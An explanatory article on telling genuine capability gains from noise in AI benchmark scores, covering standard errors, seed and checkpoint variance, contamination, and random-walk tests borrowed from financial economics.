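# Telling real capability jumps from noise in AI evaluation scores

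## What counts as a real jump in a model's scores?

AI developers track their models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and it yields a score, usually the percentage correct. Scores change a good deal during training, when developers test checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved at intervals), and from one release (a finished model that a developer publishes or deploys) to the next. Some of these changes reflect a difference in what the model can do. Others come from chance or from how people ran the test, and both kinds can look much the same on a chart of scores.

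Suppose a developer tests each checkpoint of a language model on the same 500 questions. One checkpoint answers 310 correctly, or 62%, and the next answers 330, or 66%. The team has to decide whether the four-point rise is real or luck before relying on it. If it is real, the new training data added between the two checkpoints may be worth keeping permanently.

Statisticians start with the null hypothesis, which is that nothing important changed and chance alone produced the gap. The team works out how often chance would produce a gap of four points or more, and rejects the null hypothesis only if that would happen rarely. The team can still make a false alarm, by announcing a jump when the null hypothesis is true, or a missed detection, by dismissing a real jump. Requiring a bigger gap reduces false alarms but adds missed detections, and only more or better data can reduce both. *Who Moved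 the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on rewarding improvements to AI models in open contests, cites an estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged training code, that a check relying on a single run would raise a false alarm on about one in seven useless changes.

The size of the gap that chance can produce depends on how much scores vary between runs of the same setup. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured this variation for a model they were fine-tuning (training further, on specialised data) to reason in Greek. They had spent several weeks treating flat accuracy as a fault in their data, and had built five more datasets to fix it. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random details of training such as the order in which the model sees its data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4,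 with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a single result from the average) of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation (its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points), but the variation was clearly too large for them to rely on the differences they had been interpreting. They estimated that detecting a true effect of 3.2 points 90% of the time would have taken about 40 runs of each recipe.

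The standard error of an estimate, such as an average, is how much it would typically vary if one collected the data again. For a proportion *p* correct on *n* independent questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives the first checkpoint's 62% a standard error of 2.2 points. If the two checkpoints had been tested on separate sets of 500 questions, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of 3.0 points, and a four-point rise would be unremarkable.

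The two checkpoints answered the same questions, though, which helps because a hard question lowers both scores and its difficulty cancels out when they are compared. Suppose the later checkpoint solved 45 questions that the earlier one missed, and missed 25 that the earlier one solved. The standard error of the gap is then 1.7 points, and the rise is 2.4 times as large, which exceeds the usual threshold of about two standard errors for rejecting the null hypothesis. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison could. This calculation still doesn't account for random variation in training.

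### Ability plus error

Underneath all this sits a simple equation:

observed score = ability + error

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, identify it as the core of classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and concerned human test-takers. The theory assumes that the error averages zero and has no connection with ability, so that repeated testing homes in on the true value. For two checkpoints, subtraction gives:

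change in score = change in ability + change in error

The four-point rise could therefore be four points of ability, or none, or six points of ability and two of bad luck.

Training is one source of error. Seed variance is the spread of scores among models that share a recipe but differ in initial weights or data order. Checkpoint noise is a change in score between nearby checkpoints of a single run that later checkpoints reverse. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that scores on a science test varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters.

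A benchmark also contains only some of the questions that its makers could have written, and a model may happen to do well on the ones they chose. Asking new questions reduces this item-sampling error. Repeating the same questions reduces only the error from randomness in generating answers. Language models usually pick each word, or piece of a word, by a weighted draw, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this effect by re-testing fixed checkpoints on competition mathematics with three different random seeds, and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls the two components data noise and prediction noise, and adds their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) to get the total variance.

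Test conditions are harder to handle, because their effects do not average away. Jo and Wilson argue that the classical equation is too simple for AI systems and extend it, for a question *i*, to:

score*ᵢ* = ability*ᵢ* + *s*(phrasing) + *r*(settings) + *g*(context) + … + random error*ᵢ*

The added terms stand for systematic shifts. Changing the wording, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the draws are) or the standing instructions can move the score in the same direction every time. If both checkpoints are tested under identical conditions and the shift affects them equally, it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

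A prompt format does not always affect all models equally. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, found that a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The result looked far more reasonable under a different prompt format. The team traced the low score to test questions that had leaked into the training data in that second format. Training on them seemed to make the model worse at handling the standard format's notation. The comparison models did not have this problem, so using the same prompt for every model would not have made the comparison fair.

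### Three meanings of "real"

People who call a jump real may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one can be worthless for another.

The narrowest claim is that one checkpoint truly scores higher than another on a particular set of questions. Repeating the test enough times shows whether this is true, and a single pass is enough if the models answer deterministically. Luck in training does not count as error for this claim. The Greek model that scored 68.7 may have been worse than its sibling models, whatever the reason, and a customer who will use one particular release has little reason to care how the developer's other runs would have turned out.

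A stronger claim, about the recipe, is that the new data or method would produce the gain again. The team in the example needs to know whether this is true before it keeps the data. Seed variance now counts as error, so the team has to train with several seeds under both the old recipe and the new one. Re-testing the two existing checkpoints doesn't measure that variance.

Usually, though, people care about whether a model has become better at mathematics or programming, not just at one list of problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats construct validity, whether a test measures what its makers intended, as the key issue for abstract abilities such as reasoning. Part of the problem is statistical. *Expanding the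 AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, performance across the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions of the same type, in the same format.

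The rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified was real, but it may not reflect a rise in ability. The benchmark consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. For each task, the model reads a bug report or feature request and writes a code change, which must pass tests that the model cannot see. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company examined could reproduce, for some tasks, the original human fix or details of the problem text word for word, because those tasks had been in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's own models, had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, partly because their tests required details that were missing from the task descriptions. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points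 on the benchmark, about as much as the whole six-month rise. This does not prove that memorization caused the rise, but the score alone could not rule it out, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

A training method can also reliably raise or lower a score while having little effect on ability. All 12 of the fine-tuned Greek models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked did worse than their starting model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. A drop that consistent is unlikely to be due to the random seed, and it looked like forgetting. But when they asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Fine-tuning had changed how the models gave their answers in long replies, and this change had been scored as lost knowledge.

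A jump in scores can reflect real improvement even when the test is flawed. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, as a replacement, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Even if models went from failing every broken task to passing all of them, that would account for only about 30 of the 57 points gained, leaving about 27 from tasks not judged broken. Ability very probably grew, but the overall pass rates don't show by how much.

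### Four shapes of change

The example so far has only two checkpoints. With more, the pattern of scores over time also helps show whether a jump is real. The four invented series below are identical up to checkpoint 5, where the score rises from 62 to 66.

| Shape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outlier | 60 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 66 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| Level shift | 60 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 66 | 67 | 67 | 68 |
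| Slope change | 60 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 66 | 69 | 73 | 76 |
| Random walk | 60 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 66 | 65 | 68 | 66 |

An outlier affects one checkpoint, and the series then returns to its earlier trend. After a level shift, the score stays higher but keeps growing at the old rate, here about two points every three checkpoints. A slope change alters the growth rate, so from checkpoint 5 onwards the model gains three or four points at each checkpoint. Level shifts and slope changes are both structural breaks, which are changes in the process that generates the series. The date of the change is called the breakpoint. The type of break matters a lot for forecasting because a level shift raises later scores by a fixed amount, while the effect of a slope change grows with each checkpoint.

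A random walk has no breakpoint. Each score equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step, and the step stays in the level from then on:

score at *t* = score at *t* − 1 + random step at *t*

Nothing pulls a random walk back towards an earlier line, so a run of lucky or unlucky steps can look like progress or decline. If each step has a standard deviation of two points, the total movement over 25 checkpoints has a standard deviation of ten points (two times the square root of 25), even though the process hasn't changed. At checkpoint 5, nobody could tell the four series apart. By checkpoint 8, the outlier and the slope change are recognizable, but the level shift and the random walk are still only two points apart, and a person looking at either chart could easily mistake it for the other. Telling them apart takes more data and a formal test.

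Economists long ago faced the same problem of deciding whether an apparent trend or crash in prices was more than accumulated chance. Working (1934), in *A Random-Difference Series for Use in the Analysis of Time Series*, observed that commodity prices, stock prices and indexes of business activity all resemble running totals of random numbers, which had lent support to the idea that business cycles are largely the accumulated effect of unrelated influences. Stock-market chart readers believed instead that past price patterns recur and help to predict what comes next. Fama (1965), in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, tested the random-walk theory against price data and found strong support for it. Arditti and McCollough (1978), in *Can Analysts Distinguish between Real and Randomly Generated Stock Prices?*, showed investment analysts one real chart and two artificial random ones for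 each of five well-known stocks, and the analysts could not consistently pick out the real one. But some breaks do survive testing. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, studied broader economic series such as national output and concluded that most of them were not random walks but fluctuated around a steady trend that had broken once, with either a drop in level at the crash of 1929 or a lasting slowdown after the oil shock of 1973.

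## How much do scores vary when nothing important has changed?

Judging whether a change in scores is unusual requires knowing how much scores normally vary. Researchers have measured the variation that comes from the choice of questions, randomness in the answers, the training seed and checkpoint noise. It ranges from about a tenth of a point to more than ten points, depending mostly on the test and how the model has to answer.

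### Which questions are on the test

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody sees. The standard error (SE) of a score on *n* questions, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), then describes how far the score is likely to lie from the model's average over the whole pool. For the difference between the scores of two models, A and B:

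difference, separate questions: SE = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

difference, same questions: SE = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × *r* × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. It is 1 if they get exactly the same questions right and 0 if their successes are unrelated.

Suppose both models score about 50% on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. The difference between the scores has a standard error of 3.2 points if the models answered separate sets of questions, but only 1.4 points if they answered the same set and *r* is 0.8. At the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, a gap must exceed 6.2 points to be statistically significant with separate sets, but only 2.8 points with a shared set.

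A correlation of 0.8 means that the two models get different results on only 50 of the 500 questions, which is plausible for neighbouring checkpoints but less so for two unrelated releases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and in this example to a threshold of 4.4 points. Readers can use this rule of thumb to check a published comparison when the developer hasn't released results for each question.

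These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. Underestimates like these seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

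### Asking the same question twice

Miller also gives a formula that separates item-sampling error from the randomness in a model's answers:

variance of score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K*) / *n*

where *K* is the number of answers the model gives to each question. Extra answers shrink only the second term. Suppose that the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

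Both terms are large for small tests of mathematical reasoning. The AIME, an American competition whose problems developers often use to test reasoning models, has 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Under the same assumption about difficulty, the standard error is 9.1 points with one answer per question and 5.9 with eight. Even an unlimited number of answers would only reduce it to 5.3.

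*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each, changing nothing else. Single-run scores varied by up to 15% on the 2024 AIME and by up to 13% on a 40-question set from the AMC, another math competition. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a Microsoft reasoning model, says that even two separate sets of five runs on the 2025 AIME may lead to different conclusions.

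Averaging over several answers per question reduces the noise, but scores can still vary by several points. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for two unchanged models on three years of the AIME and on HMMT, another competition. Each score is an average over eight answers per question, and the researchers repeated the whole evaluation with three seeds. The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 20.4 on HMMT with one seed and 27.1 with another. Across both models, the gap between the best and worst seed ranged from 1.2 to 6.7 points on a single test, but was 1.3 points on the average of all four. A three-point gain on one year's AIME is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement, even if each score averages eight attempts. The same gain on the average of four tests is harder to explain by randomness in the answers.

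Scores vary less on tests with more questions. *LongR* (2026) ran one checkpoint three times on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, and got scores of 35.8, 36.2 and 37.8. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used five seeds on 600 school mathematics problems and found standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.1 points. With half as many generation steps, the standard deviation of the score for the paper's own method was 4.7 times as high, although five runs give only a rough estimate of such a ratio.

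Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by lowering the sampling temperature until the model gives the same answer every time. At a temperature of zero, a true-or-false question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. The randomness within questions disappears, but the questions differ more from one another. In Miller's example, this triples the variance that no amount of repetition can remove. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found much the same pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from randomness in the answers, and at 0.2 most came from the choice of questions, but the total hardly changed.

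Keeping the results for each question allows a more precise estimate of how much scores vary between runs. Evaluators commonly run a test five times and take the standard deviation of the five overall scores, which is a very imprecise estimate. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of one calculated from the spread of answers to each question. Both estimates use the same five runs, so the more precise one requires no extra runs.

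### Agents

In an agent benchmark, the model works through each task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. An early mistake can change the rest of the attempt, and there are usually few tasks to average over. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, has fewer than 100. If two agents each solve about half of 100 tasks, the rule of thumb gives a standard error of five points for the gap between their scores, so a lead of less than about ten points could easily be luck. SWE-bench Verified is much larger, and the six-point rise in its best score is about three standard errors.

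Terminal-Bench's error bars reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. They suit claims about those tasks but are too narrow for claims about command-line skill in general, because they leave out the variation that would come from choosing different tasks (item-sampling error).

When models solve some tasks and fail others, comparing two of them on a very small agent benchmark is as noisy as on any other test of the same length. This is true even if nobody can solve the tasks by guessing, which is how some people defend such small benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* accepts that defense for extreme cases, such as a model solving a famous open problem, where a sample of one would be enough. But a model is expected to fail a test like that, and a failure gives almost no information.

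### Training the same model again

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten seven-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The models received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. The researchers tested 21 checkpoints from each run, calculated the standard deviation of the ten models' scores at each checkpoint, and averaged the results.

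One study concluded that seed variance was generally well below the 95% confidence interval that results from the limited number of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos reached an apparently opposite conclusion from their three Greek fine-tuning runs, describing training variance as roughly twice as large as sampling error.

Much of the conflict arises because Madaan and colleagues compared one standard deviation across seeds with a 95% margin, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. The table below uses their figures and adds a column for one standard error, which is the fairer comparison.

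| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation across seeds | One standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 | 8.30 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 | 3.98 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.74 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

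In Madaan and colleagues' results, the standard deviation across seeds is below the 95% margin on every test, but it exceeds one standard error on five of the 14 tests in the full set. It ranges from about 0.4 to 1.6 standard errors. Kirouane and Petrocheilos quote a sampling error of ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, one standard error is about 1.7 points, and their seed standard deviation of 4.4 points is 2.5 times as large. Three runs are too few to estimate that ratio precisely. At the lower end of their 95% interval for the standard deviation, 2.3 points, the ratio would be about 1.4, which is within the range that Madaan and colleagues found.

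The experiments also differed in ways that probably matter. Kirouane and Petrocheilos let the seed change the order of the data as well as the initial values of the weights they were training. Their models had to write out a chain of reasoning and finish with an answer in a requested form, whereas on multiple-choice tests such as HellaSwag and MMLU, Madaan and colleagues checked which option the model gave the highest probability. The run that scored 68.7 left out the requested final line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. It scored 35.6 on logic questions, while the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. Three runs are too few to tell whether it was an unlucky draw from one spread of results or belonged to a separate group of runs that fail.

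The logic scores help explain why a seed can matter so little on one test and so much on another. When a new seed changes a model's answers, most of the gains and losses cancel out. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, many times with different seeds. Two runs typically disagreed on about 8% of the questions, yet overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. We would expect this if each answer flips independently. Among 10,000 questions, 800 would flip, some from wrong to right and some from right to wrong, and the gap between two runs would typically be √800, or about 28 questions, which is 0.3 points.

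A seed can also change how a model tends to answer, which moves many answers in the same direction. In one of the Greek comparisons, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had started to answer "unknown" instead. Adding more questions of the same kind would not average out such a shift. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* looked for these shifts by running significance tests on pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the tests found significant differences more often than they would if answers flipped independently. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, they found them less often. The table shows the same contrast.

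van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied seeds over a range of smaller models. They assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was generally consistent from seed to seed. The individual answers were less so: agreement between runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, settled at about 0.5. Two of the 50 runs had final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models, and they were also the only two runs with sudden spikes in their training loss (the error that training tries to reduce). A developer can see such spikes without running any benchmark, so it makes sense to check the loss curve before interpreting an odd score.

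*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) used the 410-million-parameter runs to measure how much results on each question varied between seeds. Questions from HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (school science) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) varied more than those from other tests. But in the experiment by Madaan and colleagues, HellaSwag's score had the smallest seed variance of any test. The two results are compatible because HellaSwag has 10,042 questions, so even quite unstable answers can average out to a steady score. A developer who tests only a few hundred of them to save money would lose much of that steadiness.

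### From one checkpoint to the next

Few developers can afford to train a large model ten times, but most of them save checkpoints anyway. Heineman and colleagues asked whether movement between checkpoints could serve as a cheap substitute for seed variance. They trained 20 models of a billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and measured noise on each benchmark in four ways:

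- the standard deviation across models with different initial weights
- the standard deviation across models with different data orders
- the average movement between neighbouring checkpoints over a whole run, after subtracting the overall improvement
- the standard deviation over the last checkpoints of a single run, divided by their average score

The noise measure based on the last checkpoints correlated strongly with the other measures. Its R², the share of the variation between benchmarks that two measures have in common, was 0.82 with the measure based on initial weights, 0.86 with the one based on data order and 0.95 with the one based on movement over the whole run. Heineman and colleagues adopted it as their standard measure of noise because of this agreement and because it requires no extra training.

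These correlations show that benchmarks with more checkpoint noise tend to have more seed variance, but the two may differ in size, so a developer can't simply use one as the error bar for the other. The evidence is also limited to ordinary pretraining of fairly small models. In fine-tuning like that of the Greek models, the last checkpoints of a successful run might give no sign that another seed would go badly.

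Noise matters less on a benchmark that separates good models from bad ones by a wide margin. Heineman and colleagues combine the two properties in a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, among comparable models

noise = standard deviation over the last checkpoints / their average score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

They tested the ratio on how developers often choose between two sets of training data. A developer trains a small model on each set and hopes that the set that produces the better small model will also produce the better large one. Using 25 datasets, the researchers checked how often the ranking of small models matched the ranking of models with a billion parameters. The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings matched, while signal alone and noise alone had little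 correlation with it.

The ratio depends on model size. For models of about 1.5 billion parameters, it was 40 on HellaSwag and 0.9 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, so the whole range of MBPP scores among comparable models was smaller than one standard deviation of checkpoint noise. At 32 billion parameters, the ratio fell to 8 on HellaSwag, because the models' scores bunched together, and rose to 3.6 on MBPP.

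Adding questions did not reliably reduce noise. AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 questions generated by a language model, had more checkpoint noise than any other benchmark in the comparison, and 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, were less noisy than the full AutoBencher set. Changing the scoring method often helped more. When the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, instead of marking its answers right or wrong, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on the GSM8K mathematics problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. Madaan and colleagues also found much less noise with scores of this kind. Developers can use these scores to compare training methods, although they don't directly measure how often a model would produce a correct answer by itself.

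Averaging the scores of several checkpoints is another remedy that takes little extra compute. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the last checkpoints of both the small and the large models, the share of correct decisions based on the 30-benchmark average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. The error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score from smaller models fell from 1.03% to 0.86% on that average, and from 11.3% to 2.3% on the average of six mathematics tests. On many single benchmarks the gain was under a point, and on a few the decisions became slightly worse. Averaging helped more consistently during training. At almost every step, a running average of the scores was a better predictor of which model would finish ahead than the latest checkpoint's score.

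Averaging can help more on agent tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* followed two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, testing both on SWE-bench Verified. One run was ahead throughout. In a paired comparison with one attempt per task, its lead was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5. The improvement was this large because randomness in the answers contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of tasks. Each method was run only once, though, so seed variance could still account for the lead.

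Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) combined these checks in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, which tested whether a short warm-up on artificial data, such as strings of matching brackets, improves a language model. They averaged scores over the second half of training and called a gain stable only if it exceeded the standard deviation across those checkpoints. They also gave some models an equally long warm-up on ordinary text, which should make little difference, and it changed the average score by −0.2 to +0.4 points depending on model size. Nine of the 12 combinations of model size and training data gained at least 0.6 points from the artificial warm-up, with an average of 1.6. Most configurations had only one run, so the agreement among them is more persuasive than any one gain.

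Averages and noise estimates both become more reliable with more checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues measured the standard deviation of scores across the last 30 checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model, then tested how closely smaller samples reproduced it. Five checkpoints gave a rough estimate on almost every benchmark, but getting within 20% took about 20. Their calculation treats the scores of successive checkpoints as independent. If random variation in one score partly carries over to the next, 20 checkpoints contain less information than the calculation assumes, and a long run of high scores may come from a single chance increase that has not yet faded.

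## Do scores across checkpoints behave like a random walk?

If a chance rise in a score fades within a checkpoint or two, a developer can wait for it to pass or average it away. In a random walk the rise is permanent, so the latest score is the best guide to the model's ability, and averaging in older scores only makes the estimate out of date. The methods economists use to tell these cases apart in price data also work on scores.

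Scores across checkpoints are probably not a pure random walk, because they rise as the model learns and part of their short-term movement reverses. But researchers don't seem to have published results from applying economists' random-walk tests to benchmark scores during training, so this use of the tests is mainly a proposal.

### The random-walk hypothesis and the variance ratio

According to the random-walk hypothesis, past changes in a price do not help predict later ones. The usual explanation is competition between traders. If investors knew that a share would rise next week, they would buy it today, raising the price at once. Prices would then move only in response to news, which nobody can foresee. The hypothesis still allows a steady upward drift on top of the unpredictable steps, since investors expect some return.

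Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, tested this by comparing changes over different lengths of time. When steps are uncorrelated, their variances add up, so a two-week change has twice the variance of a one-week change, and a *q*-week change has *q* times the variance. The test uses the ratio:

variance ratio = variance of *q*-step changes / (*q* × variance of one-step changes)

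The ratio for a random walk is 1, whatever the value of *q*. A ratio above 1 means that changes tend to continue in the same direction, and a ratio below 1 means that they tend to reverse. The two-step ratio is roughly 1 plus the correlation between successive changes. Ratios over more steps also depend on correlations between changes further apart. The table gives the theoretical ratios for four kinds of series.

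| Series | Correlation of successive changes | 2 steps | 4 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure random walk | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changes that partly continue | +0.30 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| Random walk plus noise (the example below) | −0.44 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Noise around a fixed level | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Lo and MacKinlay applied the test to 1,216 weeks of US stock prices from 1962 to 1985. For an index that gave every stock equal weight, the two-week ratio was 1.30, and they rejected the random walk. When they used four-week changes instead of weekly ones, they generally could not reject it. The spacing of the data can affect the result, so someone testing checkpoints should try more than one spacing.

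Unlike the index, individual stocks had an average correlation of −3% between successive weekly changes, too small to count as evidence against a random walk. Lo and MacKinlay suggested that each stock might combine a market-wide component, whose changes partly continue from one week to the next, with its own noise, which mostly cancels out in an index. Benchmarks could plausibly show the same pattern. Noise may push the ratio for a single test well below 1, while an average of 30 tests has less noise and shows more of the model's steady improvement.

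The test needs a fairly long series. If the true process is a random walk, the standard error of the two-step ratio is about 1/√*n* for *n* changes. With 50 checkpoints it is 0.14, so a ratio of 0.56 would be about three standard errors below 1. With eight checkpoints it is 0.38, and the same ratio would be only about one standard error below 1. Even 50 checkpoints are too few to distinguish the last two rows of the table, whose four-step ratios differ by only 0.08. A low ratio is good evidence of temporary noise, but it doesn't show whether the underlying ability follows a random walk or stays constant.

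### Unit-root tests

Dickey–Fuller tests look for a tendency to return to a trend. The analyst fits this equation:

change in score = constant + trend × *t* + *α* × previous score + error

In a random walk, *α* is zero because a high score has no tendency to fall back. If *α* is −0.2, the gap between the score and its trend shrinks by about a fifth at each step. Economists call these unit-root tests because a random walk multiplies the previous level by exactly one before adding a random change.

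The random walk is the null hypothesis here, so failing to reject it does not prove that scores follow one. Rejecting it also takes strong evidence, because with 50 observations and a trend in the equation, the estimate of *α* has to be about 3.5 standard errors below zero.

Noisy scores can mislead the basic test. A score that was high by luck will probably fall next time, which makes *α* look negative even if ability itself never returns to a trend. *Early-Warning Signals of Political Risk in Stablecoin Markets* (2025) sets out an augmented version of the test, which adds earlier changes to the equation to account for such correlations between successive changes. Unit-root and variance-ratio tests have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to run both, as *Validating Weak-form Market Efficiency in United States Stock Markets* (2019) did with stock prices.

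### Estimating noise from reversals

Share prices contain something very like measurement noise. Dealers buy shares at one price (the bid) and sell them at a slightly higher one (the ask), so the latest recorded price is a little above or below the share's underlying value, depending on whether the customer was buying or selling. A price that has just moved up to the ask will often drop back to the bid at the next trade, even if the value hasn't changed.

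Roll (1984), in *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread*, used these reversals to estimate the spread, the gap between the two prices. The estimate depends on the covariance of successive price changes, which is negative when a rise tends to precede a fall:

spread = 2 × √(−covariance)

An analyst can therefore estimate the spread from trade prices alone, without seeing the dealers' quotes. Hasbrouck (2002), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Algorithms for Bayesian Estimation of Microstructure Models*, derives the result in a few lines, and the same algebra works for scores. Suppose that ability takes a random step with variance *s*² between checkpoints, and that each score adds an independent error with variance *e*²:

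ability at *t* = ability at *t* − 1 + step at *t*

score at *t* = ability at *t* + error at *t*

Subtracting the previous score gives:

change at *t* = step at *t* + error at *t* − error at *t* − 1

These three terms are independent, so the variance of the change is *s*² + 2*e*². Two successive changes have one error in common. It enters the first change with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, which makes their covariance −*e*². Changes further apart have nothing in common. An evaluator can therefore work backwards from the observed changes:

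*e*² = −covariance

*s*² = variance + 2 × covariance

For example, if the error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the steps in ability have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, one-step changes have a variance of 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Successive changes have a covariance of −1 and a correlation of −1/2.25, or −0.44. A four-step change has a variance of 4 × 0.25 + 2 = 3, because the errors in the intermediate scores cancel. The four-step variance ratio is 3/(4 × 2.25), or 0.33.

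A run with 50 checkpoints has 49 changes between consecutive checkpoints. If the steps and errors follow a normal distribution, about two of those changes will be rises or falls of more than three points, though nothing unusual has happened. The chance that at least one change will exceed four points, the size of the rise from 62 to 66 in the earlier example, is roughly 30%. Steps in ability contribute only a ninth of the variance of these changes, so the best guess from a three-point rise alone is that ability rose by a third of a point.

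This method estimates the noise from a single run without repeating any tests, but it is much worse at estimating how far ability moves. With these true values and 50 checkpoints, the estimate of *e*² has a standard error of about 0.4, which is good enough for a rough idea of the noise. The estimate of *s*² has a standard error of about 0.46, nearly twice the true value of 0.25, and will often be negative.

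The estimated covariance is sometimes positive by chance, and the formula for the noise then has no solution. Hasbrouck avoids the equivalent problem for prices by using Bayesian estimation with the spread restricted to values of zero or more.

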